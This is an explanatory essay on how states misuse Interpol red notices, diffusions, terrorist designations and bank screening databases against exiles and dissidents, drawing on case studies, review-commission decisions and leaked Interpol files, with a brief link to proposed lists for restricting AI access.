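# How authoritarian states capture international flagging systems, and what this means for AI access

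## What an international flag is and when a flagging system has been captured

International flagging systems let an accusation made in one country restrict a person in many others. Police forces use them to find fugitives, governments use them to cut off money to terrorists, and banks use them to avoid customers who may be laundering money. These systems all work in much the same way. A source, usually a state, submits a flag, which is an entry accusing someone of wrongdoing. A hub stores the flag and circulates it. Receivers such as border police or banks act on it under their own law. The person named can sometimes ask for a review, though usually only after receivers have acted.

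The arrangement works because receivers do not repeat the source's investigation. A passport officer who sees a match on a screen has a few minutes and no case file. Because receivers trust the source, a government can use the police and banks of other countries against an exile, even countries that would never knowingly help it. A worldwide list of people whom AI companies should refuse to serve would also need an accuser, a keeper of the list and companies to enforce it, so the record of the older systems is directly relevant.

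### Notices, designations and risk entries

Interpol links the police of 196 countries, and its best-known flag is the red notice. Interpol's public guide, *Red Notices*, defines it as a request to police worldwide to locate a person and provisionally arrest them pending extradition. The notice is based on a warrant or court order from the requesting country, but it is not an arrest warrant, and each member decides what legal weight to give it. A national police bureau can also send a diffusion, a similar request that goes directly to other bureaus without a published notice. A flag does damage even when nobody extradites the person. *INTERPOL's Red Notices* (2026), an article in AJIL Unbound, lists border stops, refused visas and trouble with banks and employers among the usual effects. *Weaponizing Interpol* (Lemon, 2019), which drew on interviews with 23 people from Russia, Turkey, Tajikistan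 and Uzbekistan who had been the subject of red notices, adds difficulty in renting a home and settling one's immigration status. Many people learn of the notice at an airport. Fewer than a tenth of the notices in circulation are public, Interpol told the French investigative outlet Disclose (*Revelations on the misuse of Interpol by the world's most repressive regimes*).

A terrorist designation is an official decision to put a person or group on a terrorist or sanctions list. A government can make one under its own law, and the United Nations Security Council can make one that binds every member state. The main consequence is financial. Banks must freeze the person's money, and anyone who supplies more may commit a crime. UN listings usually add a travel ban. Governments also often call people terrorists without formally listing them. *The Use of Transnational Repression in the Name of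 Security* (Siampakou, 2025) cites a count by the advocacy group Freedom House, which found that governments had used the label for 53 percent of the people they physically targeted abroad. Some of these people were on a formal list, and others faced only the accusation. Whether someone is formally listed matters a good deal to a bank, but less to an employer who is frightened by the accusation itself.

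The financial-risk entry is the least visible of these flags. Companies compile compliance databases such as World-Check from official lists and news reports, and banks screen their customers against them. A wanted notice or a domestic terrorist listing can therefore reappear as a warning at a bank in a country that had no part in the original accusation. The bank may have no legal duty to refuse the customer, but it risks very little by doing so and could be fined for keeping a bad one. The customer may then receive a letter closing the account without explanation.

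### What counts as capture

A source has captured a flagging system when it deliberately and repeatedly uses the system against people for reasons the system's own rules forbid, usually political opposition. Because the test relies on those rules, applying it does not require judging whether the source is a dictatorship or whether its laws are just. A single bad flag is misuse, which may be very serious for the person flagged but does not show that the system has become a tool of the state that sent the flag.

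The source does not need to control the hub. In 2018 Alexander Prokopchuk, who had run the Russian interior ministry's Interpol bureau, stood for president of Interpol and lost after American senators and others protested. Lemon points out that Russia had never needed the post. In 2013 Nikita Kulachenkov, an accountant at the opposition politician Alexei Navalny's anti-corruption foundation, took a piece of street art, which its creator valued at less than two dollars, off a fence in the city of Vladimir. Russian investigators opened a theft case, and Kulachenkov fled to Lithuania, where he received refugee status. Two years later, police in Cyprus detained him on a Russian diffusion. He spent three weeks in jail before the Cypriot justice minister intervened.

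Some problems look like capture to the victim but have other causes. If police stop a traveller who shares a name and birth date with a real fugitive, the flag is valid but they have identified the wrong person, which better data would fix. If a bank drops a customer over an old notice because asking questions costs more than closing the account, the problem is over-enforcement by the bank. Over-enforcement is not itself capture, but it makes capture worthwhile because a government can count on it. Lemon argues that states file requests they do not expect to win because the listing punishes the exile anyway, and because they can present it as proof that the world agrees the person is guilty.

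A state may have a sound accusation against someone who is also a dissident. Opposition politicians sometimes steal, and an exile's politics are no defence to a murder charge. The flag is legitimate if the state would have pursued anyone who did the same thing, even if the government is pleased to send it. It is difficult to establish whether the state would have done so.

### Article 3 and the weighing of mixed cases

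Interpol's main rule on forbidden reasons is Article 3 of its constitution. Interpol (1956) adopted the article's present form, which bars "any intervention or activities of a political, military, religious or racial character". Article 2 requires police cooperation to follow the spirit of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Interpol's *Repository of Practice* (2024), a guide to how its staff apply both articles, traces the idea behind Article 3 to 1930, when Interpol's predecessor recommended that wanted notices cover only crimes with no political character.

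Some offences are political by nature. Treason and espionage are the standard examples, and Interpol will not normally circulate a request based on them. Most disputed requests are mixed, with an ordinary crime such as killing or theft somewhere in a political story. For these Interpol has used a predominance test since 1951: reviewers decide whether the political or the ordinary criminal side of the case is the weightier. They look at seven things:

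- the charges and the facts underneath them
- the status of the person
- the identity of the source
- the position of other police bureaus or international bodies
- obligations under international law
- the effect on Interpol's neutrality
- the general context

The rules attach no weights to these, and everything depends on the case.

Interpol's examples show that the facts of a case count for more than the name of the offence. A request based on a political-sounding charge such as "undermining State security" will usually pass if the person took part in bombing a religious site and killed civilians. "Causing mass riots" sounds like an ordinary crime, but a request on that charge will usually fail if the person leads an opposition group that demonstrated after a contested election. One diffusion accused a man of murdering a police officer, while its summary of facts described him handing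 out leaflets that called for a change of the constitutional system. Reviewers can also split charges that come from separate events. In one request, they struck out a charge of insulting a former president and kept one of illegally obtaining weapons.

Interpol openly acknowledges a large gap in all this. Its staff do not weigh evidence or decide guilt, which they leave to courts. They can spot a murder charge when the alleged conduct is distributing leaflets, but a competently invented fraud charge, with dates, sums and a coherent account of who did what, is much harder to detect.

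An exile charged with fraud is therefore the hardest case for the definition. Siampakou reports that, according to advocates, China most often cites financial crimes when it requests red notices. She also describes how Poland detained the Azerbaijani opposition activist Dashgyn Agalarli in January 2020 over alleged tax evasion. A government can use financial charges to hide its purpose, but the charges are sometimes true, particularly when the accused once held office.

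Interpol used to give politicians more protection. A 1984 resolution treated offences connected with their political activities as falling under Article 3. Ten years later the General Assembly decided that this rested on a mistake, and politicians have faced the ordinary test since. In practice, Interpol looks for personal gain. It published a red notice for a former president who had used an emergency decree to award a contract without a tender, after the requesting country explained that he had profited from several million dollars of excess charges. It refused one for another former president, whom a coup had removed, because his alleged embezzlement consisted of economic decisions that brought him no benefit. Interpol also considers timing. It declined a request for the head of a city district who was accused of large bribes, an ordinary crime. He openly opposed the ruling party, and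 the authorities had opened four criminal cases against him after he refused to resign, two years after the alleged conduct.

The Commission for the Control of Interpol's Files (CCF), the independent body that rules on complaints from people named in the files, applies the same test. In a *Decision of the Commission* from 2019, it kept a red notice for a manager in a state-owned conglomerate who argued that his prosecution was political. He was not a politician, and his only link to the previous administration was the one shared by everyone in a government-appointed post. The Commission accepted that there might be political elements, but he had not shown that they outweighed the alleged fraud. A *Decision of the Commission* from 2018 concerned a business executive accused of corruption, whose companies were in arbitration against the requesting state. The tribunal temporarily ordered that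 state not to seek red notices, and an arrest warrant followed one day later. The state then asked Interpol for a red notice without mentioning the order. The Commission saw possible political elements and a risk to Interpol's neutrality. It put off a firm ruling on the political question while it studied the other complaints, and eventually found the data non-compliant.

The Commission's *Table of Contents* for its published decisions tags 18 decisions from 2017 to 2023 with "political character". Eleven went against the source of the data, and seven left the data in place, three of them with an update. These figures are not a success rate, because the Commission chooses which decisions to publish, but they do show that claiming a case is political does not settle it.

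If the exile may really have committed fraud, the useful question is whether the state would have flagged a loyal supporter for the same conduct. Interpol's test is similar but not identical. Its reviewers weigh the whole case, and a serious enough ordinary crime can outweigh the state's political motive for pursuing that suspect. A flag can therefore pass review and still be part of a pattern of capture. A false charge is also not necessarily a sign of capture, because prosecutors make mistakes in nonpolitical cases too.

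### Debts

A source can capture a flagging system without targeting dissidents. Interpol's rules also bar red notices that arise from private disputes, and critics have long accused the United Arab Emirates of using Interpol to collect debts. According to Red Notice Monitor, a lawyers' blog, lenders in the UAE commonly require borrowers to hand over post-dated cheques covering the whole repayment period. If the borrower falls behind and the lender presents a cheque, it bounces. Where bouncing a cheque is a crime, the unpaid loan becomes a criminal case, which can support a red notice against a borrower who has gone home.

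Statewatch's *INTERPOL misused as international debt collectors* records that the campaign group Fair Trials International complained about this in a letter to Ronald Noble, then Interpol's secretary general. Interpol now says that an unfunded cheque cannot support a red notice unless the person wrote it with fraudulent or malicious intent. That exception is reasonable, since some people do write cheques to cheat, but it leaves room for argument. Of the four published decisions that the Commission tags with unfunded cheques, three went against the notice. In the fourth, the Commission (2018) upheld five red notices against a single businessman, all for cheques.

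Under the definition, debt notices count as capture if officials keep sending them knowing that the rules forbid it. It is doubtful that officials know this. A police bureau that forwards every warrant its courts produce may be careless rather than scheming, and the notices benefit a private lender. Notices sent after Interpol had spelled out the rule would be much better evidence of knowledge than earlier ones. Lemon notes that the UAE gave Interpol 54 million dollars in 2017, roughly what all the other members paid in statutory contributions. That is a good reason to worry about Interpol's independence, but it does not show that the money bought any notices.

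### Paul Watson

Japan's pursuit of Paul Watson is a useful test because Japan is a democracy. Watson founded Sea Shepherd, whose ships confront whalers at sea. In September 2012 Interpol announced a red notice for him at Japan's request. The charges were breaking into a vessel, damage to property, obstruction of business and injury, over two incidents in the Antarctic Ocean in February 2010. In March 2012 Interpol had told its members that it would not publish a notice for Watson because its lawyers were not satisfied that the request met the rules. It published one for Costa Rica that August, over a different incident, after he broke bail in Germany and Costa Rica supplied more information.

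Disclose's *Interpol misused to hunt down anti-whaling activist Paul Watson*, which draws on internal Interpol documents, sets out Japan's case against Watson. He allegedly ordered a New Zealand activist, Peter Bethune, to board the whaler Shonan Maru 2, where Bethune threw a bottle of butyric acid and a crewman suffered facial burns that needed a week's treatment. Watson and Sea Shepherd say it was a harmless stink ball. Bethune at first said he had acted on Watson's orders, and he received a two-year suspended sentence in Japan. He later withdrew the statement. Watson's lawyers put the retraction before the CCF in 2013, but the Japanese police replied that it was questionable, and the notice stayed in place.

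Danish police arrested Watson in Greenland in July 2024, and he spent five months in prison before Denmark refused to extradite him. In July 2025 Interpol confirmed that the CCF had deleted the notice. The CCF wrote that Japan had "vigorously engaged" with it and took this as a possible sign that politics played a part, according to AP's *Interpol takes anti-whaling campaigner Paul Watson off its most-wanted list*. Watson's lawyer said the CCF had also cited disproportionate charges, the years that had passed and several countries' refusal to act, according to AFP's *Interpol lifts red notice against activist* (2025). Interpol said the deletion was not a judgement on the merits. AFP's *Japan vows to pursue anti-whaling activist Watson despite Interpol decision* (2025) reports that Japan called the deletion "extremely regrettable" and said its own warrant was still valid.

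Disclose counts the affair as misuse by a democracy, which it calls rare. That is a fair reading, but the Commission's wording is softer. It hinted at political motives but did not find that Japan had invented the charges. It also relied on facts that did not exist in 2012, including Denmark's refusal, so the flag may have been defensible at first. And one notice against one man is not repeated use. The case supports a charge of misuse but not of capture. The distinction made little difference to Watson, who told Disclose that he had not been home to Canada since 2012 and had missed his brother's funeral. But it matters for the design of safeguards, because a hub that checked only authoritarian states' requests would not have checked Japan's.

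### What the evidence can prove about intent

Capture is a claim about officials' motives, but most of the available evidence concerns their actions. An overturned flag proves that a reviewer found a breach of the rules, but the breach may be unrelated to politics. The Commission has struck down notices with issues such as family disputes and vague descriptions of the crime. An upheld flag proves even less, because the Commission does not test the evidence. Deletions also do not measure how common abuse is. Lemon cites a rough estimate for 2016 that Interpol deleted 1.3 percent of red notices, but thinks the true share of abusive notices is significantly higher because many people do not know they are in the database and so never complain.

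Leaked files can show what the hub knew. Disclose and the BBC obtained thousands of internal Interpol documents, including a January 2025 memo in which the general secretariat wrote that Turkey's requests "continue to be a challenge", with a higher share of non-compliant files than in most countries. The memo shows that Interpol knew of the problem by then. But a leak from the hub would rarely contain an order to prosecute someone for their opinions, because a ministry in the source country would hold that order. Journalists also see only what the leaker passes on, and Interpol told the BBC that some of the accusations were based on misunderstandings of its procedures or on factual errors, according to JURIST's *Leaked Interpol files reveal states abuse red notices to target dissidents*.

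Victims' accounts are the best evidence of how a flag affects a person's life, and often the only source for facts that the requesting state left out. They are weaker evidence of the state's motive, because the person flagged has an obvious interest in calling the case political, a real fraudster would tell the same story, and researchers mostly meet those who got out and found a lawyer.

A state's intent is easiest to see in a pattern of requests. Interpol allows its reviewers to consider a request alongside others from the same country, including ones it has already refused, and what a state does after a refusal can also reveal its intent. Interpol had placed Belarus under closer supervision for abusing its channels. Then, in August 2024, police at the border between Albania and Greece arrested Veronika Tsepkalo, a Belarusian opposition figure, and seized her car because someone had reported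 it to Interpol as stolen. Disclose found that Belarus had gained access to databases that Interpol monitors less closely than red notices, and that Interpol removed 83 vehicles linked to Belarus about two months after the ruse was discovered. Nobody has shown that all 83 belonged to critics of the government. Still, it is hard to explain as clerical error when a state turns to a less closely monitored channel after the main one comes under supervision, and catches an opponent with it.

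## The wanted notice: how Interpol turns one state's request into a worldwide alert

A red notice begins as a domestic criminal case. A prosecutor brings a charge, a judge or another authority issues an arrest warrant, and the suspect turns out to be abroad. The police then take the case to their National Central Bureau, the office that connects a country's police to Interpol. Each government staffs and runs its own bureau, and Bromund (2025) stresses in *How the Abuse of Interpol Contributes to Transnational Repression* that these bureaus are not branches of Interpol. The officials who decide what to send to Interpol's headquarters in Lyon therefore work for the state that wants the arrest.

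### What the state has to send

*Rules on the Processing of Data* (Interpol, 2023) requires the alleged offence to be a serious ordinary crime. If the state wants to put the person on trial, the offence must carry a maximum sentence of at least two years. If a court has already passed sentence, the term, or what remains of it, must be at least six months. The bureau must supply details that identify the person, a short summary of the facts, the charge, the law behind it, the maximum penalty, a reference to a valid warrant and an assurance that the country will seek extradition after an arrest.

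Under the rules, a state requesting a notice must supply a copy of the warrant only where possible, and it does not have to supply evidence. Interpol's staff therefore work mainly from the accusing state's description of the case. The rules also require them to presume that whatever a national bureau enters is accurate unless something raises a doubt. Bromund considers this presumption one of two root causes of abuse, along with the fact that most of Interpol's members are not fully free countries. He also thinks Interpol could not exist without the presumption, because if it investigated its members' claims, it would be an international police agency, and no government would want to join.

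A vetting unit in Lyon reviews the request. If the request passes, Interpol informs every national bureau the same day and adds the notice to a database that all of them can search.

According to Bromund, Interpol's vetting unit normally reviews a diffusion only after the bureau has sent it out. Under the rules, a bureau must use a diffusion if it wants to reach only selected countries or if its request does not qualify for a notice. When a request falls short of the requirements for a notice, Interpol's staff are supposed to suggest a diffusion instead, provided the data are good enough for one. A weaker request can thus reach foreign police before Interpol has checked it. States used the two channels about equally in 2023, with 12,260 new red notices and 11,709 diffusions seeking a wanted person, according to Bromund's figures.

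### From a border check to a courtroom

Bromund writes that nearly every Interpol member checks passports at its borders against Interpol's databases, and that many European hotels scan passports at check-in. When a search finds a match, the system alerts the bureau that searched and Interpol's headquarters in Lyon. It can also alert the bureau that made the entry.

A red notice does not oblige any country to arrest the person. Interpol does ask a country that finds them to tell the requesting state immediately, as far as the country's own law and treaties allow. Bromund reads the obligation even more narrowly, saying that membership does not require a state to act or share any information. But being reported to the requesting state can by itself harm an exile, because that government knows where its opponent was found even if it later loses its extradition case.

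Police often make the arrest anyway, in some places because the law accepts the notice as sufficient grounds. Bromund's rough rule is that countries with legal systems derived from Britain's do not allow an arrest on a red notice alone, while countries with systems derived from France's often do. Red Notice Monitor's *Back to Basics Part 2* explains that since a 2020 act, British police can arrest someone without a domestic warrant at the request of a government Britain trusts, once the National Crime Agency has certified the request.

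Elsewhere the reason is closer to habit. *INTERPOL's Red Notices* cites *Khadzhiev v. Bulgaria*, a 2014 European Court of Human Rights judgment, as an example of how readily authorities accept an Interpol listing alone as grounds for detention. A border officer also has good reason to detain the person, because he will be held responsible if he lets a murderer through, but can blame the country that sent the notice if he holds an innocent person for two nights.

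In the United States, police cannot arrest someone on a notice alone, but immigration officers can detain a foreigner and begin removal proceedings. Government lawyers can also cite the notice as a sign that an asylum seeker has committed a serious nonpolitical crime, which would make that person ineligible for asylum. In 2015 the immigration enforcement agency announced that it had recently arrested and removed 27 people on the basis of red notices. In 2023 it issued guidance meant to keep abusive notices out of such cases, but Bromund notes that the guidance does not cover cases already under way.

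After an arrest for extradition, the requesting state has to send its documents within a deadline, and a court in the arresting country decides under its own law. This is often the first time a judge outside the accusing state has looked at the case. American and European courts have often, but not always, refused to send people back on abusive alerts, and a refusal can take weeks or months. Disclose's *How Moscow tracks down its opponents thanks to Interpol* describes the case of Eugene Lavrenchuk, a Ukrainian theatre and opera director who had run a theatre in Moscow. Italian police detained him in Naples in December 2021 on a Russian diffusion accusing him of fraud. He spent 35 days in jail and two more months under house arrest. Interpol eventually removed his name because it judged the case political.

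One court's refusal does not bind other countries, and an alert can still cause trouble after it is deleted. Disclose's *Interpol turning blind eye to persecution by Tajik dictatorship* describes the case of Shabnam Khudoydodova, an activist in a banned Tajik reform movement. In 2015, border guards stopped her between Belarus and Poland on a red notice for terrorism, and she spent eight months in a Belarusian jail. Interpol removed the notice, but she says officers at European airports still detained her three times between 2018 and 2023. Poland, where she now lives as a refugee, had also entered her in a separate Interpol counter-terrorism file, where her name stayed for more than three years. She learned of that file from the reporters.

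### The files leaked in 2026

Interpol publishes the worldwide number of notices but not how many each country has requested. The country figures come from files leaked to Disclose and the BBC. Disclose began publishing its *Interpol Files* (2026) on 26 January 2026, alongside reporting by the BBC. The files came from a whistleblower, according to Amnesty International's *Misuse of Interpol Red Notices to Target Dissidents a Grave Institutional Failure* (2026), and included confidential reports, messages between national bureaus and tables of the notices in circulation.

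The reporters used the tables to rank countries by their number of active red notices in late September 2024. They read hundreds of emails between police forces and took the results of complaints from papers prepared for Interpol's Executive Committee. They then traced and interviewed people named in the files. Interpol's press office told Disclose that about 86,000 red notices were active, but it would not break the total down by country.

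Russia had the most, with 4,817, followed by Peru with 4,457 and Tajikistan with 3,493. China came seventh and Turkey ninth.

These counts alone do not show abuse. They cover notices that have accumulated over years, so a bureau that forwards every warrant and seldom withdraws old ones will rank high without singling anyone out. Disclose notes that 21 of the top 30 countries, or 70 percent, were not democracies by the Economist's index. About 60 percent of Interpol's members were rated less than "free" in the Freedom House ratings Bromund cites. The two indexes classify countries differently, but undemocratic states do not seem much more common at the top of the table than in Interpol as a whole.

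The leak also shows that Russia's share of red notices is much lower than Interpol's website suggests, because the site lists only some of them. Red Notice Monitor reports a Freedom House finding that Russia accounts for around 38 percent of public red notices, but its 4,817 notices are less than 6 percent of the 86,000 in circulation. The figures are from somewhat different dates, but the gap is too wide for that to explain. Russia evidently publishes a far larger share of its notices than other countries do.

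Tajikistan's figure is the most striking because the country has only about ten million people, which makes one active red notice for roughly every 2,900 inhabitants. Its bureau has said for a decade that the notices reflect the number of young Tajiks drawn to Islamic State's Central Asian wing. Such recruits do exist, so the explanation has some basis. Disclose found at least 14 Tajik opponents and ordinary Muslims whom it considers wrongly pursued, including Khudoydodova. Those cases are good evidence of misuse, but they don't show what share of the 3,493 notices is false.

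### What the Russian figures show

The evidence on Russia is better because it includes the results of complaints. Over the past decade, at least 700 people wanted by Russia complained to the CCF, Interpol's review body, and at least 400 of them got a red notice or diffusion cancelled, according to Free Russia Forum's *Interpol Shared Travel Data of Russians Living Abroad with Russia* (2026), which summarises the journalists' findings. For 2024 alone, Disclose counts 194 files linked to Russia, close to half of which broke Interpol's rules. One Disclose article describes the 194 as files the CCF reviewed that year, and another describes them as people who complained that year, who may not be the same group.

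The leak also showed that Interpol approved 90 percent of Russian requests even after it introduced extra checks on them in 2022, according to the Freedom House report *Collaboration and Resistance* (Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan, 2026). Red Notice Monitor calls the gap between that approval rate and the success rate of complaints the clearest available measure of the system's false positives.

The success rate of complaints would be a fair measure of abuse only if the people who complain resembled the people who do not. Someone with a plainly political case and a good lawyer is more likely to complain than a fugitive embezzler, which would make the Russian notices look worse than they are. But the figures leave out abusive flags that nobody challenges. Complaints are also few compared with flags. In September 2024 Russia had more than 10,000 alerts in circulation, counting its red notices and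 5,240 diffusions, while the 700 known complaints are spread over ten years. The figures show that reviewers applying Interpol's own rules have overturned Russian flags at least 400 times, but not that half of Russia's alerts are abusive.

A January 2025 memo offers evidence that the repeated breaches in that record were deliberate. In it, Interpol staff described "flagrant violations" by Moscow. Disclose reports that Russian officers had sent messages about notices Interpol had already declared non-compliant, and about people who had criticised the authorities or the war in Ukraine. A bureau may misjudge the rules once, but it is much harder for it to plead ignorance after Interpol has ruled on the same case.

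### Igor Pestrikov

Pestrikov was a major shareholder in the Solikamsk Magnesium Plant, whose metals go into military hardware, among other things. The Russian authorities wanted to nationalise the plant. In 2022 he refused to sell to buyers the government had designated, according to JURIST, and that June the authorities accused him of abetting the misappropriation of funds. He fled with his family to France and applied for asylum, and Russia sent a diffusion.

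No one arrested him, but for almost two years the flag kept him from travelling outside France or renting an apartment, and his bank accounts were frozen. He complained to the CCF, which took seven months to decide. On 17 April 2024 he learned that Interpol had removed the diffusion. The reviewers had found the Russian police's information "formulaic" and the case mostly political.

Pestrikov's quarrel with the state was over a factory, and he was not a politician or a campaigner. Bromund argues that this is typical, since much and perhaps most of the activity that breaks Interpol's ban on political cases targets people who are not overtly political. The decision found that Russia had not described a crime convincingly enough to outweigh the political side of the case, but it did not clear Pestrikov of the charge.

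### Ivania Cruz and Rudy Joya

Cruz and Joya are lawyers and spokespeople for UNIDEHC, a Salvadoran group that has documented arbitrary detentions under the state of emergency El Salvador declared in 2022. The group also supported a community called La Floresta. According to Protect Lawyers' *Ivania Cruz and Rudy Joya*, officers took a safe holding private documents during a raid in February 2025, and prosecutors issued arrest warrants the same day for both lawyers, who were already out of the country. A colleague and 24 community leaders went to jail in the same case.

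Interpol issued red notices for the two lawyers in May 2025, according to Freedom House, or in July, according to Protect Lawyers. Both had applied for asylum in Spain. On 2 September Spanish police summoned them to a station in Madrid. El Salvador Now's *Interpol notices against Salvadoran activists constitute an act of transnational repression* (2025) reports that police told Joya the appointment was about his asylum claim, then detained him and handed him over to the National Court. The court ordered both lawyers to surrender their passports, stay in Spain and report every 15 days.

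Supporters presented this as a victory. CISPES's *Spanish National High Court Blocks Bukele's Attempt to Use INTERPOL* reports Cruz saying that the court had put their protected status ahead of any international arrest. But the extradition proceedings continued, and in November UN human rights experts were still urging Spain to refuse extradition. JURIST's *UN experts condemn use of Interpol red notices against human rights defenders* (2025) reports that the experts said the charges appeared "to be without basis" and linked them directly to the lawyers' human rights work. The experts also wrote to Interpol, a step one international lawyer described as a first for the UN's special rapporteurs.

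Interpol eventually revoked the notices as politically motivated, and Spain granted both lawyers asylum in early 2026. The safeguards worked, but only with help from a sympathetic host country, a public campaign and the United Nations, and the lawyers spent months under restrictions much like bail conditions.

### Yassir Arman

Arman leads a Sudanese opposition movement and has long criticised the country's military rulers. In September 2024 Sudan's attorney general announced that he was pursuing leaders of Tagadum, a civilian coalition, on charges of collaborating with the paramilitary force that has fought the army since April 2023. Sudan Tribune's *Kenya detains Sudanese politician Arman on Interpol request* (2025) gives this as background to Arman's arrest. The Kenyan newspaper The Standard reported that the notice dated from January 2025. Dabanga's *SPLM-N head Yasser Arman detained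 at Nairobi airport* lists the accusations as terrorism, sedition, incitement and crimes against the state.

On 5 March 2025, immigration officers stopped the Sudanese pro-democracy leader Arman when he landed in Nairobi for talks with foreign diplomats about the war. They took him to the Kenyan Interpol office for questioning, then let him go to a hotel without his travel documents. By his own account in Sudan Tribune's *Sudanese pro-democracy leader Arman released after brief detention in Kenya* (2025), officials from the president's office and the foreign ministry telephoned him the next morning, Kenyan officers returned the documents, and he was free.

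The notice should have been easy to catch. Sedition and crimes against the state are among the political offences that Interpol does not normally circulate, and a news search would have shown who Arman was. Bromund finds it hard to think of a credible reason for publishing the notice and suggests that some of Interpol's failures are simply mistakes. Arman's quick release is not very reassuring, because Kenya's government knew him and had reason to want him free. A Sudanese shopkeeper with the same notice, and no call from the president's office, would probably have been held longer.

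### Why the charge is so often fraud, tax or extremism

Arman's notice was unusually blunt. A government that has thought about Interpol's rules will choose an ordinary crime with a maximum sentence of two years or more, preferably one that is hard for Interpol's staff in Lyon to check. IHR Advisors' *The Zero Cost Weapon*, by lawyers who challenge such notices, lists the usual choices as fraud, embezzlement, tax evasion and, increasingly, extremism or terrorism. The lawyers say these charges are easy to fabricate and hard to disprove.

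Financial charges are convenient for the accusing state. A fraud charge may need only a real contract, a real payment and a claim about what the accused intended, whereas a murder charge normally needs a victim whose death someone can verify. The state often holds the company records and tax files, while the accused has fled and may have left the papers behind. Foreign police also recognise the offence, because every country punishes fraud. The people a government wants to reach have often handled money. Pestrikov, for example, owned shares in a factory, and Lavrenchuk ran a theatre for ten years. The Belarusian filmmaker Andrei Hnyot spent a year in detention on tax charges that Verfassungsblog's *Repression Through Interpol* (2026) describes as fabricated.

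Terrorism became a useful accusation after Interpol changed its own practice. *INTERPOL's Red Notices* recounts that until the mid-1980s Interpol treated terrorism as a political matter, which its constitution barred it from handling. In 1984 its General Assembly made cooperation possible on certain acts, such as aircraft hijacking. In 1998 it condemned terrorism of every kind, and notices on the subject multiplied after the attacks of 11 September 2001. An accusation that used to disqualify a request now makes it look urgent, though few people would want to return to the old rule, under which Interpol could do little about hijackers.

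Extremism charges also let a government treat a person's associations as the crime. Tajikistan banned the Islamic Renaissance Party in 2015. Disclose describes a party supporter who fled to Turkey with his wife and six children, after which the Tajik bureau obtained red notices accusing both parents and children of fighting for Islamic State. In late 2022, border police in Eastern Europe stopped one of the sons, and a court ordered his arrest solely on Interpol's information. He spent forty days in prison. The CCF examined the file in October 2023 and found no precise information about anything he had done for Islamic State.

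### What Freedom House counts

In Freedom House's database of transnational repression, Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan recorded 126 new incidents for 2025, including 49 detentions and 48 unlawful deportations. Interpol notices played a part in at least 11 of those detentions and deportations. Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan name the governments of Egypt, Kuwait and Turkmenistan in connection with these cases.

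Eleven is few for a system with 86,000 active notices, and it certainly understates abuse. Freedom House's database covers direct, physical acts, so a flag counts only if it leads to detention or deportation and researchers hear of it. Pestrikov lost his bank accounts and his freedom to travel, but an identical case in 2025 would not have counted. Red Notice Monitor's list of omissions includes diffusions that never become public, unexplained visa refusals, and accounts that banks close for "compliance" reasons. The barristers who write Red Notice Monitor earn their living from such cases and so have an interest in making the problem look large, but the omissions follow from Freedom House's definition of an incident. For comparison, the CCF removed the files of at least 322 complainants in 2024, though many of those cases had nothing to do with dissidents.

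The count is more useful for following the worst outcomes over time than for estimating how many people are affected.

### Interpol's defence

The strongest argument for Interpol is that it helps to catch dangerous fugitives. Disclose itself credits the organisation with a part in the arrests of Radovan Karadzic and Ratko Mladic, later convicted over the Srebrenica genocide, and of the Calabrian mafia boss Rocco Morabito. Interpol's *International fugitive hunt leads to 85 arrests* describes a more routine operation, a six-month campaign in 2025 in which investigators from 17 countries worked on 184 high-priority cases. They arrested 85 people wanted under red notices and located 18 more. Even Bromund, one of Interpol's most persistent critics, writes that Interpol, or something very much like it, needs to exist.

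Interpol also says that it has tightened its checks. It set up its vetting unit in 2016, and the *NDTF Factsheet Compliance Review* states that since 2018 the unit has also been reviewing existing notices and diffusions, including those issued before the unit existed. When Interpol cancels an alert, it asks all members to delete the information from their national databases. The leaked files contain some evidence that the checks work. Between January and April 2024, Interpol blocked 14 Russian requests before they went out, including seven that targeted judges and the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, which had issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin.

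Amnesty International responded to the leak by calling for an independent investigation and for the suspension of states that misuse notices. Interpol had placed Russia under special measures in 2022 and has overturned hundreds of Russia's flags, so Amnesty overstates its case when it accuses Interpol of failing "to sanction or even challenge" repeat offenders. Disclose and the BBC report that Interpol has since relaxed those measures. Amnesty's complaint that the scale of the problem became public only through a whistleblower is better founded.

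The two sides disagree most about how common abuse is. Jürgen Stock, Interpol's secretary general until November 2024, used to say that only about 5 percent of red notices were controversial. Bromund thinks the figure comes from the vetting unit's rejections, in which case it leaves out every abusive request the unit missed. Even if the figure is right, it is not reassuring, because 5 percent of 86,000 notices is 4,300. Bromund concludes that nobody knows the true rate, and that it can't be calculated from the published totals because they mix rejections of new requests with cancellations of notices from earlier years.

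Interpol could narrow the disagreement by publishing how many requests it receives, refuses and later deletes for each country, but it still declines to release these figures. Charlie Magri, who worked at Interpol for six years and now represents people challenging red notices, told Disclose that without country data the statistics offer "only a shallow view".

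## The terrorist designation: who may list whom, and under what definition

A government can usually designate an exile as a terrorist on its own, by a cabinet decision, whereas a request for a red notice has to get past Interpol's staff. Foreign banks and police may still act on the designation. How much scrutiny a name receives depends on whether it is listed by the Security Council, a single government or a regional body.

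### The Security Council's list

In 1999, UN Security Council Resolution 1267 ordered states to freeze the Taliban's money to press them into handing over Osama bin Laden. *Blacklisted*, a 2010 study of terrorist lists by Sullivan and Hayes, traces how the Council then widened the sanctions. In 2000 it added bin Laden's associates. In January 2002 it removed the need for a link to a particular territory, so the list could cover anyone in the world associated with al-Qaida or the Taliban, with no time limit. The list now covers al-Qaida and Islamic State.

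A committee of all 15 Security Council members runs the list. Any UN member state can nominate a name. Under the rules Sullivan and Hayes describe, each committee member had five working days to object, and the nomination was approved if none did. Sullivan and Hayes found that the committee routinely accepted nominations with little or no discussion. Some nominations rested on secret intelligence. Martin Scheinin, then the UN special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, wrote in the study's foreword that a state could apparently get a name listed by asserting that it had such intelligence, without sharing it.

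"Associated with" is broad enough to cover financing, recruiting for and supplying arms to the listed groups, as well as "otherwise supporting" them. But the nominating state must still allege a connection to particular organisations, which gives some protection to a dissident who has only criticised a government.

### Lists that each state makes alone

The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1373 soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The resolution requires every state to freeze the assets of people who commit, attempt or help with terrorist acts. It contains no list of names, and each state decides for itself whom to list. A listed person can in principle challenge the listing in a national court, but this helps only where courts are willing to overrule the government.

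A government that puts its critics on a national terrorist list can claim to be carrying out Security Council Resolution 1373. The claim is hard to disprove because the resolution limits listing to people involved in terrorist acts but leaves states to define those acts. A government can therefore stay within the rule by writing a wider definition into its own law. Interpol's constitution, by contrast, forbids political cases, so a reviewer can check a request against that rule.

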